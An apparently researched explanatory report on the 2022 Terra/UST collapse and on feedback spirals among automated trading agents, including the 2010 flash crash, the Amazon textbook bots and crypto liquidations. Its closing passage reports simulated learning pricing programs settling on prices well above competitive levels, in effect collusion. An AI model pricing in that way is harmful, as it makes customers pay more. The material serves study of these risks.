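| Who swapped | UST swapped | Number of swaps | Average size (UST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified contract | 687m | 19,122 | 36,000 |
| Another unidentified contract | 446m | 6,513 | 68,000 |
| Alameda Research | 314m | 157 | 2,000,000 |
| Eight other arbitrageurs | 807m | 14,796 | 55,000 |
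| Ten Terraform bots | 825m | 5,269 | 157,000 |

The two unidentified contracts traded on differences between the swap's rate and the price on Astroport, Terra's main trading contract. The busier one averaged a swap every half minute, day and night, for a week. Alameda, a trading firm closely tied to the exchange FTX, made 157 swaps of about 2 million UST, which look more like a person's decisions. Liu and colleagues think the firm's connection to FTX made it easier to sell its LUNA before the price moved.

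Of the addresses in the table, only Alameda's and one of the smaller arbitrageurs' had money in Anchor. The others were trading for the margin rather than fleeing, and that margin grew as depositors became more desperate. Their trades turned the run on UST into a huge increase in the supply of LUNA.

The rest of the loop ran automatically in code. As the oracle reported lower LUNA prices, the swap contract created more LUNA per UST. Anchor's loans added to the selling. A borrower could owe up to 80% of the value of the LUNA put up as collateral. If someone owed 75 UST against $100 of LUNA and LUNA fell by 10%, the debt rose to 83% of the collateral's value, so the contract auctioned the LUNA to bidders who repaid the loan. The winning bidder then owned a falling asset and had a strong reason to sell it.

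No person had to approve any of this, and only the rising fee slowed the swaps. Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of LUNA rose from under 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to about $0.000001.

Each LUNA carried a vote on how to run the network, so anyone who swapped enough UST at these prices could outvote the existing owners. To keep its dominant position, Terraform chose to swap a large amount of its own UST for LUNA, which created still more LUNA. The process ended only when the swap was suspended on 13 May, with fewer than 2 billion UST left in Anchor. According to Snyder, LFG owned 1.8 billion UST and 222 million LUNA three days later. At LUNA's 13 May price, that LUNA was worth about $220.

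The trading bots didn't start the run, but they kept swapping UST for new LUNA long after a cautious person might have paused. It is hard to say how much they added to the collapse. Human traders would have had the same incentive to swap and got the same terms from the contract, only more slowly, and we can't observe the same collapse without bots.

### Who lost the most

Liu and colleagues also examined about 160,000 addresses that had at least 100 UST in Anchor. They compared the value of each address's tokens on 6 May with what was left at the end of 13 May, adjusting for transfers in and out.

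| UST in Anchor before the run | Addresses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60.1% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46.3% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 36.7% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 31.9% |
| Over 10 million | 109 | 26.6% |

Small depositors lost more mainly because they left later. The largest addresses had withdrawn almost everything from Anchor by the end of 12 May, when those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST still had about half their balance there. Those with under 1,000 UST were on average still adding money until 10 May. All of them could see the same ledger, but few small savers could follow it hour by hour or work out what it meant.

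The method probably makes large holders' results look slightly better than they were. It values tokens at the moment they leave an address, so UST sent to an exchange at 99 cents counts as 99 cents, even if the owner then sold it at 80 cents. But that could hardly explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

Among addresses of similar size, those that had used more exchanges or had moved tokens between blockchains lost a few percentage points less, so trading experience seems to have helped. But the longer an address had existed, the more its owner tended to lose. Some owners of older addresses had seen UST lose its dollar peg in May 2021 and then recover. All the measured characteristics together, including size, explain only about 12% of the variation in losses, so much of it depended on things the ledger doesn't record.

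### Why the peg survived in May 2021

UST's earlier break from its peg began in much the same way. On 19 May 2021 China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and LUNA fell from $16 to $4, which brought its total value close to that of UST. Wealthy depositors withdrew from Anchor while small ones kept depositing. UST fell as much as 10% below a dollar, then returned to its peg within days.

Ordinary arbitrage contributed little to UST's recovery. Four addresses bought 135 million UST on Curve, and Liu and colleagues think the discount would have been much larger without them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a third party restored the peg by buying UST. That party was later identified as the trading firm Jump Trading, which made net purchases of more than 62 million UST between 23 and 27 May and allegedly received tokens from Terraform at a steep discount in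 return. Terraform made nearly all the swaps from UST into LUNA and presumably kept the new LUNA. Swaps do little harm to LUNA's price if nobody sells the new LUNA, so the spiral never started.

Liu and colleagues give the small supply of UST as a critical reason why this worked. With 2 to 2.5 billion in existence, Terraform could act as a lender of last resort. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 defence was bigger even relative to the supply: $2.5 billion is over 13% of 18.5 billion UST, while the four addresses' purchases came to about 6% of the UST in 2021. (Other buying in 2021 would narrow the difference.)

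Secrecy probably mattered too. In 2021 holders saw the price recover and didn't know anyone was propping it up, so they concluded the mechanism worked. They stopped withdrawing from Anchor and began depositing again. In 2022 they knew who was buying and could compare LFG's reserve with the amount of UST that might come to market. A $2.5 billion rescue would have been hard to hide in any case.

The hidden rescue also made the later collapse worse. Investors weren't told that UST had needed a friendly trading firm to survive a bad week in May 2021, and its supply grew more than sevenfold over the next year.

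### Attack, fraud or run?

Liu and colleagues attribute the 2022 collapse to growing doubts about whether the system could last, and consider manipulation by a single outside party unlikely. The order of events supports this explanation. LUNA was falling, the subsidy was unaffordable and depositors were leaving weeks before Wallet A sold anything. The evening sales of 7 May moved UST by 2.5% at most, and Terraform had reversed most of that by midnight. UST's peg broke two days later, when a far larger group of holders was leaving.

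Somebody could still have chosen the moment in order to profit. The system was so close to failure that it wouldn't have taken large trades to bring it down. Blockchain records show who moved tokens, but they don't show motives or bets against UST and LUNA placed elsewhere.

In February 2026 Snyder sued Jane Street, one of the world's largest trading firms, for insider trading and market manipulation. Snyder alleges that Jane Street got confidential information through an employee who had interned at Terraform, sold its UST on 7 May, just before the collapse, and so hastened it. Liu and colleagues had already noted an allegation that Wallet A belonged to Jane Street and Wallet B to Celsius, a crypto lender.

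Jane Street denies the claims. According to DL News' *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse*, it argues that its largest sale, of 85 million UST, came ten minutes after the supposedly secret information was visible to the market. Terraform's withdrawal from Curve had been on the public ledger since 21:44. Jane Street also says it started betting against the tokens on 8 May, before it allegedly heard about a rescue package. Its argument about the 85 million UST sale doesn't address what happened earlier that day. If Wallet A was Jane Street's, the firm had been sending UST to Binance since five in the morning. It could have been acting on a tip, or on the same worries that had been driving depositors away since April.

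Jane Street asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. In June, Snyder urged the court to let it go ahead, according to *Jane Street Used Tips To Dodge Losses, Terraform Says* (Price, 2026). The accusations remain unproven. Even if Snyder proved all of them, they would better explain why the run began that weekend than why 18.5 billion UST had so little backing.

In April 2024, a jury in the SEC's civil case found Kwon and Terraform liable for defrauding investors. The SEC had argued, among other things, that Kwon secretly sought outside help and then credited the algorithm with the May 2021 recovery. Kwon later pleaded guilty to criminal fraud and was sentenced in December 2025 to 15 years in prison, as Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026) notes.

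The fraud helps explain how UST got so big and why people trusted it, but the run required no further deception. Much of the weakness was public. Liu and colleagues stress that, unlike in a classic Ponzi scheme, anyone could look up Anchor's subsidies on the blockchain, though it's unclear how many investors understood them. An honest founder with the same contracts, the same interest rate and the same 18.5 billion UST would have been vulnerable to the same run, although honesty about May 2021 might have kept the amount of UST much lower.

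Jump's part in that rescue is still before the courts. Snyder sued the firm for $4 billion in December 2025, alleging that it manipulated the market and profited from Terraform's collapse. Jump called the suit a "transparent attempt" to avoid the $4.4 billion that Terraform owes the SEC. Investors have also sued Jump. One case failed in January 2026 because the California court had no jurisdiction over Jump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Escapes Investor Suit Over Crypto Collapse for Now* (2026). The court did not rule on the substance of the claims. In a separate proposed class action, investors accuse Jump of misleading them and manipulating the market for Terraform's stablecoins before the collapse. A judge has allowed most of their claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*, but the investors have yet to prove them.

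## When do automated agents that react to each other produce a spiral?

Terra's contracts were unusual, but the loop in its collapse was simple: people and programs sold because a price was falling, and their sales made it fall further. Programs that trade shares, electricity or anything else can produce the same loop if five conditions hold together:

1. The agents watch a common signal, such as a market price.
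2. Their own actions move that signal.
3. They respond in the direction that pushes it further, for example by selling when the price falls.
4. The buyers on the other side, or the reserves meant to support the price, are too small to absorb the selling.
5. The loop runs faster than anyone can intervene.

A program that buys when the price drops also reacts to the price and moves it, but it steadies the market. It is hard to tell from outside whether such programs dominate. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a theoretical study, proves that limits on volatility, turnover or the frequency of losses cannot distinguish a stabilising population of agents from a destabilising one. The difference shows up only in how trading in one period relates to trading in the next.

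### Loop gain

Suppose a market has N agents, and each sells b shares for every dollar the price falls. Each share sold lowers the price by λ dollars, which is its price impact. There are also value buyers, who think the share is worth more than its price and buy v shares for every dollar it falls. If the price drops by $1, the agents sell Nb shares, the value buyers take v of them, and the rest push the price down again by

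g = λ(Nb − v)

dollars. This is the loop gain, the size of the next price fall that one dollar of price fall sets off. The next fall of g dollars sets off another of g × g dollars, and so on. If g is between 0 and 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

dollars. If g is 1 or more, the falls don't shrink and the price doesn't settle. The table uses made-up values: λ is 0.0004, b is 5, and there are no value buyers.

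| Agents | Loop gain | Total fall after a first fall of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | $1.67 |
| 400 | 0.8 | $5 |
| 450 | 0.9 | $10 |
| 490 | 0.98 | $50 |
| 500 | 1 | Does not settle |

Going from 200 agents to 400 triples the fall, but adding another 90 multiplies it by ten. A market can therefore absorb many shocks as agents are added, then fall much further after a similar shock. Value buyers greatly reduce the fall. If they buy 1,000 shares for each dollar the price drops, the loop gain with 500 agents drops to 0.6 and the total fall is $2.50.

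*The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (Inoua, 2015) derives the same multiplier from speculators who buy when they expect a price to rise and sell when they expect it to fall. There too, the gain increases with the number of traders and decreases with liquidity, the amount of trading a market can absorb without a big change in price.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is only an illustration. It has no delays, no limits on what agents own, and a constant price impact.

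Delays can help, because they give buyers time to arrive before the next round of selling. Limits on holdings also stop many spirals. If each of the 500 agents owns 20 shares, they can sell only 10,000 in total. That lowers the price by $4, so an initial fall of $1 stops at a total of $5. Terra lacked this protection because the swap contract created more LUNA for as long as people had UST to redeem.

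Changes in liquidity usually make a spiral more likely. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) describes a feedback loop between volatility and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller accepts. Larger price swings go with a wider spread, which can lead to still larger swings. Price impact (λ) is therefore likely to rise in a crisis. With 400 agents, an increase in λ from 0.0004 to 0.0005 raises the loop gain from 0.8 to 1.

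Inoua shows that when the gain varies at random, a market can be stable over the long run and still turn ordinary shocks into extreme price moves. Suppose the gain in each period has a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being 1.5. The average gain is a safe 0.6, but three periods in a row at 1.5 would turn a fall of $1 into a further fall of $3.38.

The speed of the first fall can also matter. Many traders use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price is a set distance below some reference level. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) models a market where that level is a moving average of past prices. A cascade becomes possible when the loop gain exceeds 1. Without value buyers, the loop gain is price impact multiplied by the extra selling that a slightly larger drop triggers. A slow decline triggers few orders because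 it pulls the average down too. If traders have set their orders 4% below the average, a 6% fall in an afternoon will trigger them, but the same fall over a year may not.

Bainier and colleagues have not yet applied their threshold to real markets, so it's unclear how often it matters. The threshold would have offered UST little protection, because holders compared UST with a fixed price of one dollar and even a slow decline would have alarmed them.

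### Estimates from real markets

Nobody can observe N, b and v directly, but researchers can estimate a related quantity, the branching ratio. This is the average number of further market events, such as orders or price changes, that each event directly triggers. They estimate it by fitting a Hawkes model, in which events arrive at a background rate and each one temporarily raises the chance of more.

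*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) applied this method to US markets from 1998 to 2010 and found that the ratio had been above 0.7 since 2007. At 0.7, each outside event leads to about 3.3 events in total. Growth in trading does not explain the increase.

These estimates easily come out too high. When news arrives in bursts, a model that assumes a steady background rate counts the extra activity as traders reacting to each other. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) reports that a more flexible background rate lowered the estimate from 0.89 to 0.54 in one trading session and from 0.84 to 0.47 in another. In the first session, that lowers the multiplier from about 9 to about 2. The 2012 study used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which should remove much of the error, but perhaps not all.

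Electricity markets may be even more reactive. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) covers 2,787 contracts and finds a ratio close to 1, which means almost all orders are responses to earlier ones. The ratio was barely higher when the market was under stress.

The branching ratio measures how strongly traders react to each other, whereas loop gain also depends on the direction of their reactions. If one trader's sale prompts another to buy, the purchase counts as a reaction even though it supports the price. A branching ratio near 1 therefore does not mean that prices are about to collapse.

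### Three routes to the same crash

Two crashes can look alike on a price chart and have quite different causes.

**Agents react to each other's trades.** Each round of selling causes the next, as in the formula. UST holders who left because others were leaving are an example.

**Agents react alike to outside news.** Suppose 500 programs read the same profit warning and each sells 5 shares. With λ at 0.0004, the price falls by $1 and stays there. The fall may be sudden, but it isn't a spiral, because the programs don't sell again until there is more news.

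Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, show this in a model of AI traders whose signals share the same errors. If the traders' predictions do not feed back into the values they predict, the shared errors make prices more volatile, but the multiplier is exactly 1. With feedback, AI adoption makes extreme losses an estimated 18 to 54% larger. That range is rough because Meng and Chen infer the strength of the feedback from how long prices stay away from fundamental value, which could have other causes. It also isn't an estimate of g, because a higher price impact lowers the gain in their formula but raises it here.

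Correlated behaviour, where agents act alike because they share models, data or instructions, makes a spiral more likely if the agents respond to price in the same way. Suppose that for each dollar the price falls, 300 of the 500 agents sell 5 shares each and the other 200 buy 5 each. Most of these trades cancel out, and the loop gain is 0.2. If all 500 run the same model and sell, the loop gain is 1.

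**Rules force sales.** Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money, and must keep its own stake at 20% of the total. If the shares lose 5%, the fund has $95 million of shares and a stake of $15 million. To get back to 20%, it has to sell $20 million of shares, four times what it lost. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) models this process across many institutions. Their sales lower prices, which causes losses for everyone holding the same assets and forces more sales, until the system settles. This can happen without anyone watching other traders or having an opinion about the market. Anchor's auctions of borrowers' LUNA worked in a similar way.

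Mutual reaction and forced selling are loops of Terra's kind. A common response to news is not, although it can start either of them.

Price data can help distinguish feedback loops from reactions to news. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, matched five years of trading data on 300 stocks with news about each company. Volatility rose abruptly after news, but it built up at an increasing pace before jumps without news and took longer to die down afterwards. They could classify individual jumps from this pattern alone. The pattern probably can't separate voluntary selling from forced selling, since both would build up gradually.

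*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (Novotny, 2026) compared simulated traders following a price they were moving themselves with traders following an equally strong outside signal. The first group left the market without buyers or without sellers about seven times as often, though the stress rose smoothly and never became a crash.

### Terra and an ordinary share market

| Condition | Terra in May 2022 | Ordinary share market |
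|---|---|---|
| Common signal | UST and LUNA prices, and withdrawals on a public ledger | Share prices and orders |
| Agents move the signal | Strongly, because redeeming UST created LUNA for traders to sell | Usually a little, but more when few people are trading |
| Responses push it further | Depositors left and arbitrageurs sold LUNA | Mixed: some programs sell when prices fall and others buy |
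| Too few buyers or reserves | About $2.5 billion to defend 18.5 billion UST | Usually enough buyers, but they can withdraw for a while |
| Too fast to stop | The swap ran day and night for six days before its suspension | Programs trade in fractions of a second, but exchanges can pause trading |

Terra's run was slow by the standards of automated trading. People had time to stop the swap, but they did so only when LUNA was almost worthless. Whether a spiral is too fast to stop depends on who can intervene and how long they take to decide.

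The decisive difference from UST is that a share has a fundamental value that can draw buyers back. Suppose a company earns $5 per share a year, and automated selling pushes its share price from $100 to $50 without harming its business. A buyer now pays half as much for the same earnings, so more people want to buy and v rises. In the UST collapse, v shrank because LUNA, which backed UST, was losing value too.

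This is partly a matter of degree. A bank whose share price collapses may lose depositors, which makes its business worth less. Fundamental value also takes time to stop a fall in price, because someone has to notice that the price is too low and have the money to buy. In a flash crash, a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours, those buyers arrive only after much of the damage is done.

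### How researchers describe feedback among AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of dangers that arise when AI systems interact, lists feedback loops among the ways agents that adapt to each other can destabilise a system. Its main market example is the 2010 flash crash, and it focuses mainly on speed. Competition pushes firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who have little time to react when something goes wrong.

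Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents with similar strategies may all sell at once because they follow the same or closely related signals. This could become much worse if a few AI models make the decisions for very many seemingly different agents. Such selling could keep going and become a spiral if the agents share a response to prices, whereas a shared news feed would produce a single drop.

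The simplest example of such a spiral is from 2011, when two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. The prices could rise without any sales because each bot based its price on the other's. If one bot always charged 1% less than its rival and the other 25% more, each round would multiply the price by about 1.24. A $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

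*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes herding, in which agents follow others instead of their own information, among trading bots in an electricity market. A favourable forecast leads several bots to buy, which raises the price slightly. Other bots and human traders respond to the rise by buying too. Trade media then report the rise, which attracts more buyers. The first purchases are only a shared reaction to news, and the loop begins when traders buy because the price is rising. The bubble bursts after an outside shock, or when enough traders take their profits.

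In this account, agents that trade on fundamental value dampen the loop by selling in bubbles and buying in crashes, like the value buyers in the formula. But Darius and colleagues expect that mixing them with trend-followers and manipulative agents could produce an irregular series of bubbles instead of a stable price. Their scenario is hypothetical and they did not test it with an experiment. They also acknowledge that real trading agents may not follow a trend indefinitely.

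Neither account of feedback discusses stablecoins. Both take their examples from goods or assets with some value of their own, so they don't consider Terra's particular weakness, a backing that disappears as the price falls. Applying Terra's lesson to AI agents is therefore an argument by analogy. When the Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' survey in February 2025, it noted in *New Report* that most of the dynamics the survey describes had not yet emerged.

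By August 2026, the concern had spread beyond finance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, says AI agents could expose markets outside high-frequency trading to loops similar in speed and scale to the familiar ones in bank runs and flash crashes. In its example, a seller cuts a price slightly, and a huge number of shoppers' AI agents switch to that seller at once. The agents then all react to the seller's response. If rival sellers also cut their prices, prices could spiral downwards. If the first seller raises the price to cope with the demand, the agents may all leave again, and the price will swing back and forth.

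## Has this already happened among automated agents in real markets?

Programs reacting to each other have pushed real prices a long way on a bookselling site, in the American share market and on crypto exchanges. Most of these programs followed rules that people had written, so the cases are good evidence about automated agents in general but weaker evidence about AI agents.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

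In April 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers were offering new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the two sellers' prices climb over the next week and working out the rules behind them.

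Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made profnath's copy very slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

or an increase of about 27%. The table starts from the day when bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57.

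| Rounds later | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.78m | $3.54m |
| 2 | $4.48m | $5.69m |
| 4 | $7.21m | $9.16m |
| 6 | $11.59m | $14.73m |
| 8 | $18.65m | $23.70m |

The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, within about $50 of the price calculated from the two multipliers. Eisen could only infer the rules from outside, but a match this close leaves little doubt about them.

Each rule made some sense. A seller who has the book wants to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have a copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it always asked for more than profnath. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been just below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

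The price kept rising past $3 million even though there had been no customers at $2 million. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Eisen assumes somebody had finally noticed.

This loop was slow. Starting from $134.97, the price would need 51 rounds to return to its peak, or more than seven weeks at one round a day. Anyone at either firm could have stopped the loop during that time, but apparently nobody was looking, and neither program had an upper limit.

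### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody had to buy the book at $23 million, but people did sell shares at absurd prices in the flash crash of 2010, because programs were trading with each other in one of the world's busiest markets. The Dow Jones index of leading American companies lost about 1,000 points between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. New York time and regained nearly all of them in the next 15 minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news about the economy or the companies could explain such a move.

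The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth roughly $55,000. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the day in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning.

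At 2:32 a fund manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes. The firm had sold that many contracts once before, using both human traders and programs that also took price and time into account, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

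The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. After accumulating about 3,300 contracts, they started to sell. Few investors wanted to keep the contracts, so the fast traders increasingly sold them to each other, and each trade added to the volume that set the sell program's pace. If these trades raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to own the contracts. The economist Donald Marron described this loop as central to the crash in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

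| Time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3%, and fast traders sell some 2,000 of the contracts they have bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
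| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

A loop of this kind can sustain itself only if each sale sets off enough trading. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to h contracts of trading in total, as traders pass it along. The program then sells another 0.09h contracts in response. If h is 5, it sells only 0.45 more contracts for each one it sold before, so the extra selling dies out. The extra selling grows only if h is above about 11.

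It's hard to tell how large h was. In a 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, a study that began inside the CFTC, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe trading during the episode as 14 times the size of the sale. That ratio doesn't show how much trading the sale caused, because when a program sells 9% of all contracts, total trading is always about 11 times its sales, even if it causes none of the other trading.

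CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected to the regulators' account as soon as it appeared. According to CME Group (2010), the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's trading, more than half of them changed hands while the price was rising, and the program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The last figure weakens the case for the volume loop. Because the program based its selling on the previous minute's trading volume, it fell behind when trading surged, so its share of sales was below target when the price was falling fastest.

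The program's share of all trading is still a poor measure of its effect, because so much of that trading was the same contracts going back and forth. A better measure counts only investors who were building up or reducing a position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 of those contracts, slightly more than the difference between the two. If everyone else had traded the same way without it, buying and selling would have roughly balanced.

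The speed of the sale probably mattered as well as its size. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared five crashes with a formula that predicts how far a sale of a given size should move the price. The price fell further than predicted in 2010 and less than predicted in 1929, when selling was slower. They suggest that rapid selling makes the temporary part of a price fall larger. Five crashes are a small sample, and markets changed a lot between 1929 and 2010, but the finding fits the contrast between the five-hour sale and the 20-minute one.

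### How far were the fast traders to blame?

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis on this point between versions of their study. They had records showing which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and compared those accounts' behaviour on 6 May with the three days before.

The 2014 version concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In its example of their normal trading, only 100 contracts' worth of buy orders remain at a price of 1,000. Fast traders see that the price is about to drop, so they sell to those last buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, they buy back at the lower price and make $1,250. Slower traders have to accept that lower price. On a calm day, this trading only makes the price change a few milliseconds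 sooner. When everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buy orders faster, and slower firms that normally stand ready to buy may withdraw.

The trading records support this description of their business. Over the three ordinary days, fast traders made 34% of all sales that filled a waiting buy order, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before the price fell to a new level. Their share of the first 100 contracts at the new price was only 15%.

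In the final version, Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) keep these measurements but leave out the conclusion that the fast traders made the crash worse. Their main finding is that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change while prices were falling. They also stress that these traders could have absorbed little of the 75,000-contract sale, since they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or more than 6,000 together with the slower dealers.

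The two conclusions are compatible. A program can follow the same rule as on any other day and do much more harm when buyers are scarce, because the loop gain is higher. The fast traders' unchanged behaviour therefore shows that they didn't panic, but they could still have amplified the fall.

They weren't the only ones doing this. On 6 May their share of those last 100 sales before a price drop fell to 39%, while the share of a mixed group the study calls opportunistic traders rose from 21% to 34%. Many of these were probably arbitrageurs who traded futures against stocks. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the records are confidential and the CFTC closed off academic access after the first results came out.

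### What ended the fall, and where it continued

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed. The sell program was less than halfway through by then, and it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising. So a lack of buyers must have been at least as important as the sale. The shares behind the futures were worth the same as at lunchtime, and traders started buying once they had a moment to see that.

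The regulators and CME Group both credit the pause for the recovery, and its timing is good evidence for this. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the labeling of late trade reports may also explain it. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, had been increasingly delayed since about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label these trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, and returned when they could trust them again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery. The regulators had considered data delays and did not think they were the main cause.

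The pause applied only to the futures. Firms that trade individual shares had set their own programs to stop trading when prices moved too far. Each pause was a precaution, but so many firms stopped at once that some shares had practically no buyers left. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Orders to sell at any price were matched with one-cent placeholder bids, which dealers had entered only because the rules required them to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

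Other explanations of the crash persist. In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Aldrich and colleagues found many such orders far from the current price, but little or no relationship between orders at that distance and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash.

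Bart Yueshen, who studied the Flash Crash with Albert Menkveld, thinks its cause remains unknown. He writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same thing in different markets drifted apart shortly before the fall. At the widest point, E-minis were over 1% cheaper than SPY. Arbitrage should have closed that gap. While it stayed open, the big seller could sell only to buyers in its own market, and it lost an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million by trading at poor prices.

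### Forced sales on crypto exchanges, 10 October 2025

In the flash crash, traders' own programs did the selling, but on crypto exchanges the exchange's software often does it. A trader might put down $1,000 to control $10,000 worth of bitcoin. If bitcoin falls by almost 10%, the deposit is nearly gone, so the exchange closes the position without asking the trader. It does this by selling the bitcoin, which can set off the same loop as Anchor's auctions of LUNA.

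On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 to around $105,000 that day, and many smaller tokens briefly lost more than half their value. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The true total was probably higher, since Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one forced closure per second. But traders' own losses on these positions were much smaller, because the total counts the full value of each position ($10,000 in the example) and not the trader's deposit ($1,000).

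The tariff announcement would have lowered prices even without a loop. How much the forced sales added is uncertain, because traders reacting to the news, dealers withdrawing or software closing positions can each cause the same drop, and the CoinGlass total doesn't separate their effects.

The loop is easier to see in the price of one stablecoin, USDe. Its issuer, Ethena, backs it with cryptocurrencies and with bets against those same cryptocurrencies, so losses on one side roughly cancel gains on the other. Unlike UST, USDe therefore has outside reserves. Binance let traders use USDe as collateral and valued it at Binance's own market price. That price fell to about $0.65, while on Curve, the exchange where the first large UST sales of May 2022 took place, USDe stayed within about a cent of a dollar.

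A trader might hold 10,000 USDe as collateral for positions that require $8,000. At $1 per coin, the collateral is worth more than required. At $0.75 it is worth only $7,500, so the software closes the positions and may sell the USDe to cover the losses. Any such sale lowers USDe's price on Binance further and reduces the value of every other trader's USDe collateral. A lending service that valued the coin by its reserves, or by its price across several exchanges, would have had no reason to sell.

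According to Binance, the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, and USDe's severe fall came after 21:36. If so, the fall in USDe can't have caused the wider crash, although some traders suspected it had. Binance had an interest in saying this, but anyone can check the times against public price records.

USDe soon returned to about a dollar. The price drop on one exchange hadn't reduced the value of its reserves, and Ethena kept redeeming coins, so USDe was a bargain at 65 cents, whereas someone who bought UST at that price in 2022 got a claim on LUNA. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers who had used USDe and two other tokens as collateral, and it changed how it valued those tokens.

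### When pricing programs settle down

Programs that react to each other's prices often reach a stable result, though not always a good one for customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, starting with no information about it. After each round, each program received the other's price and its own profit. Over time, it made the choices that had been profitable more often.

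After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(profit reached − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

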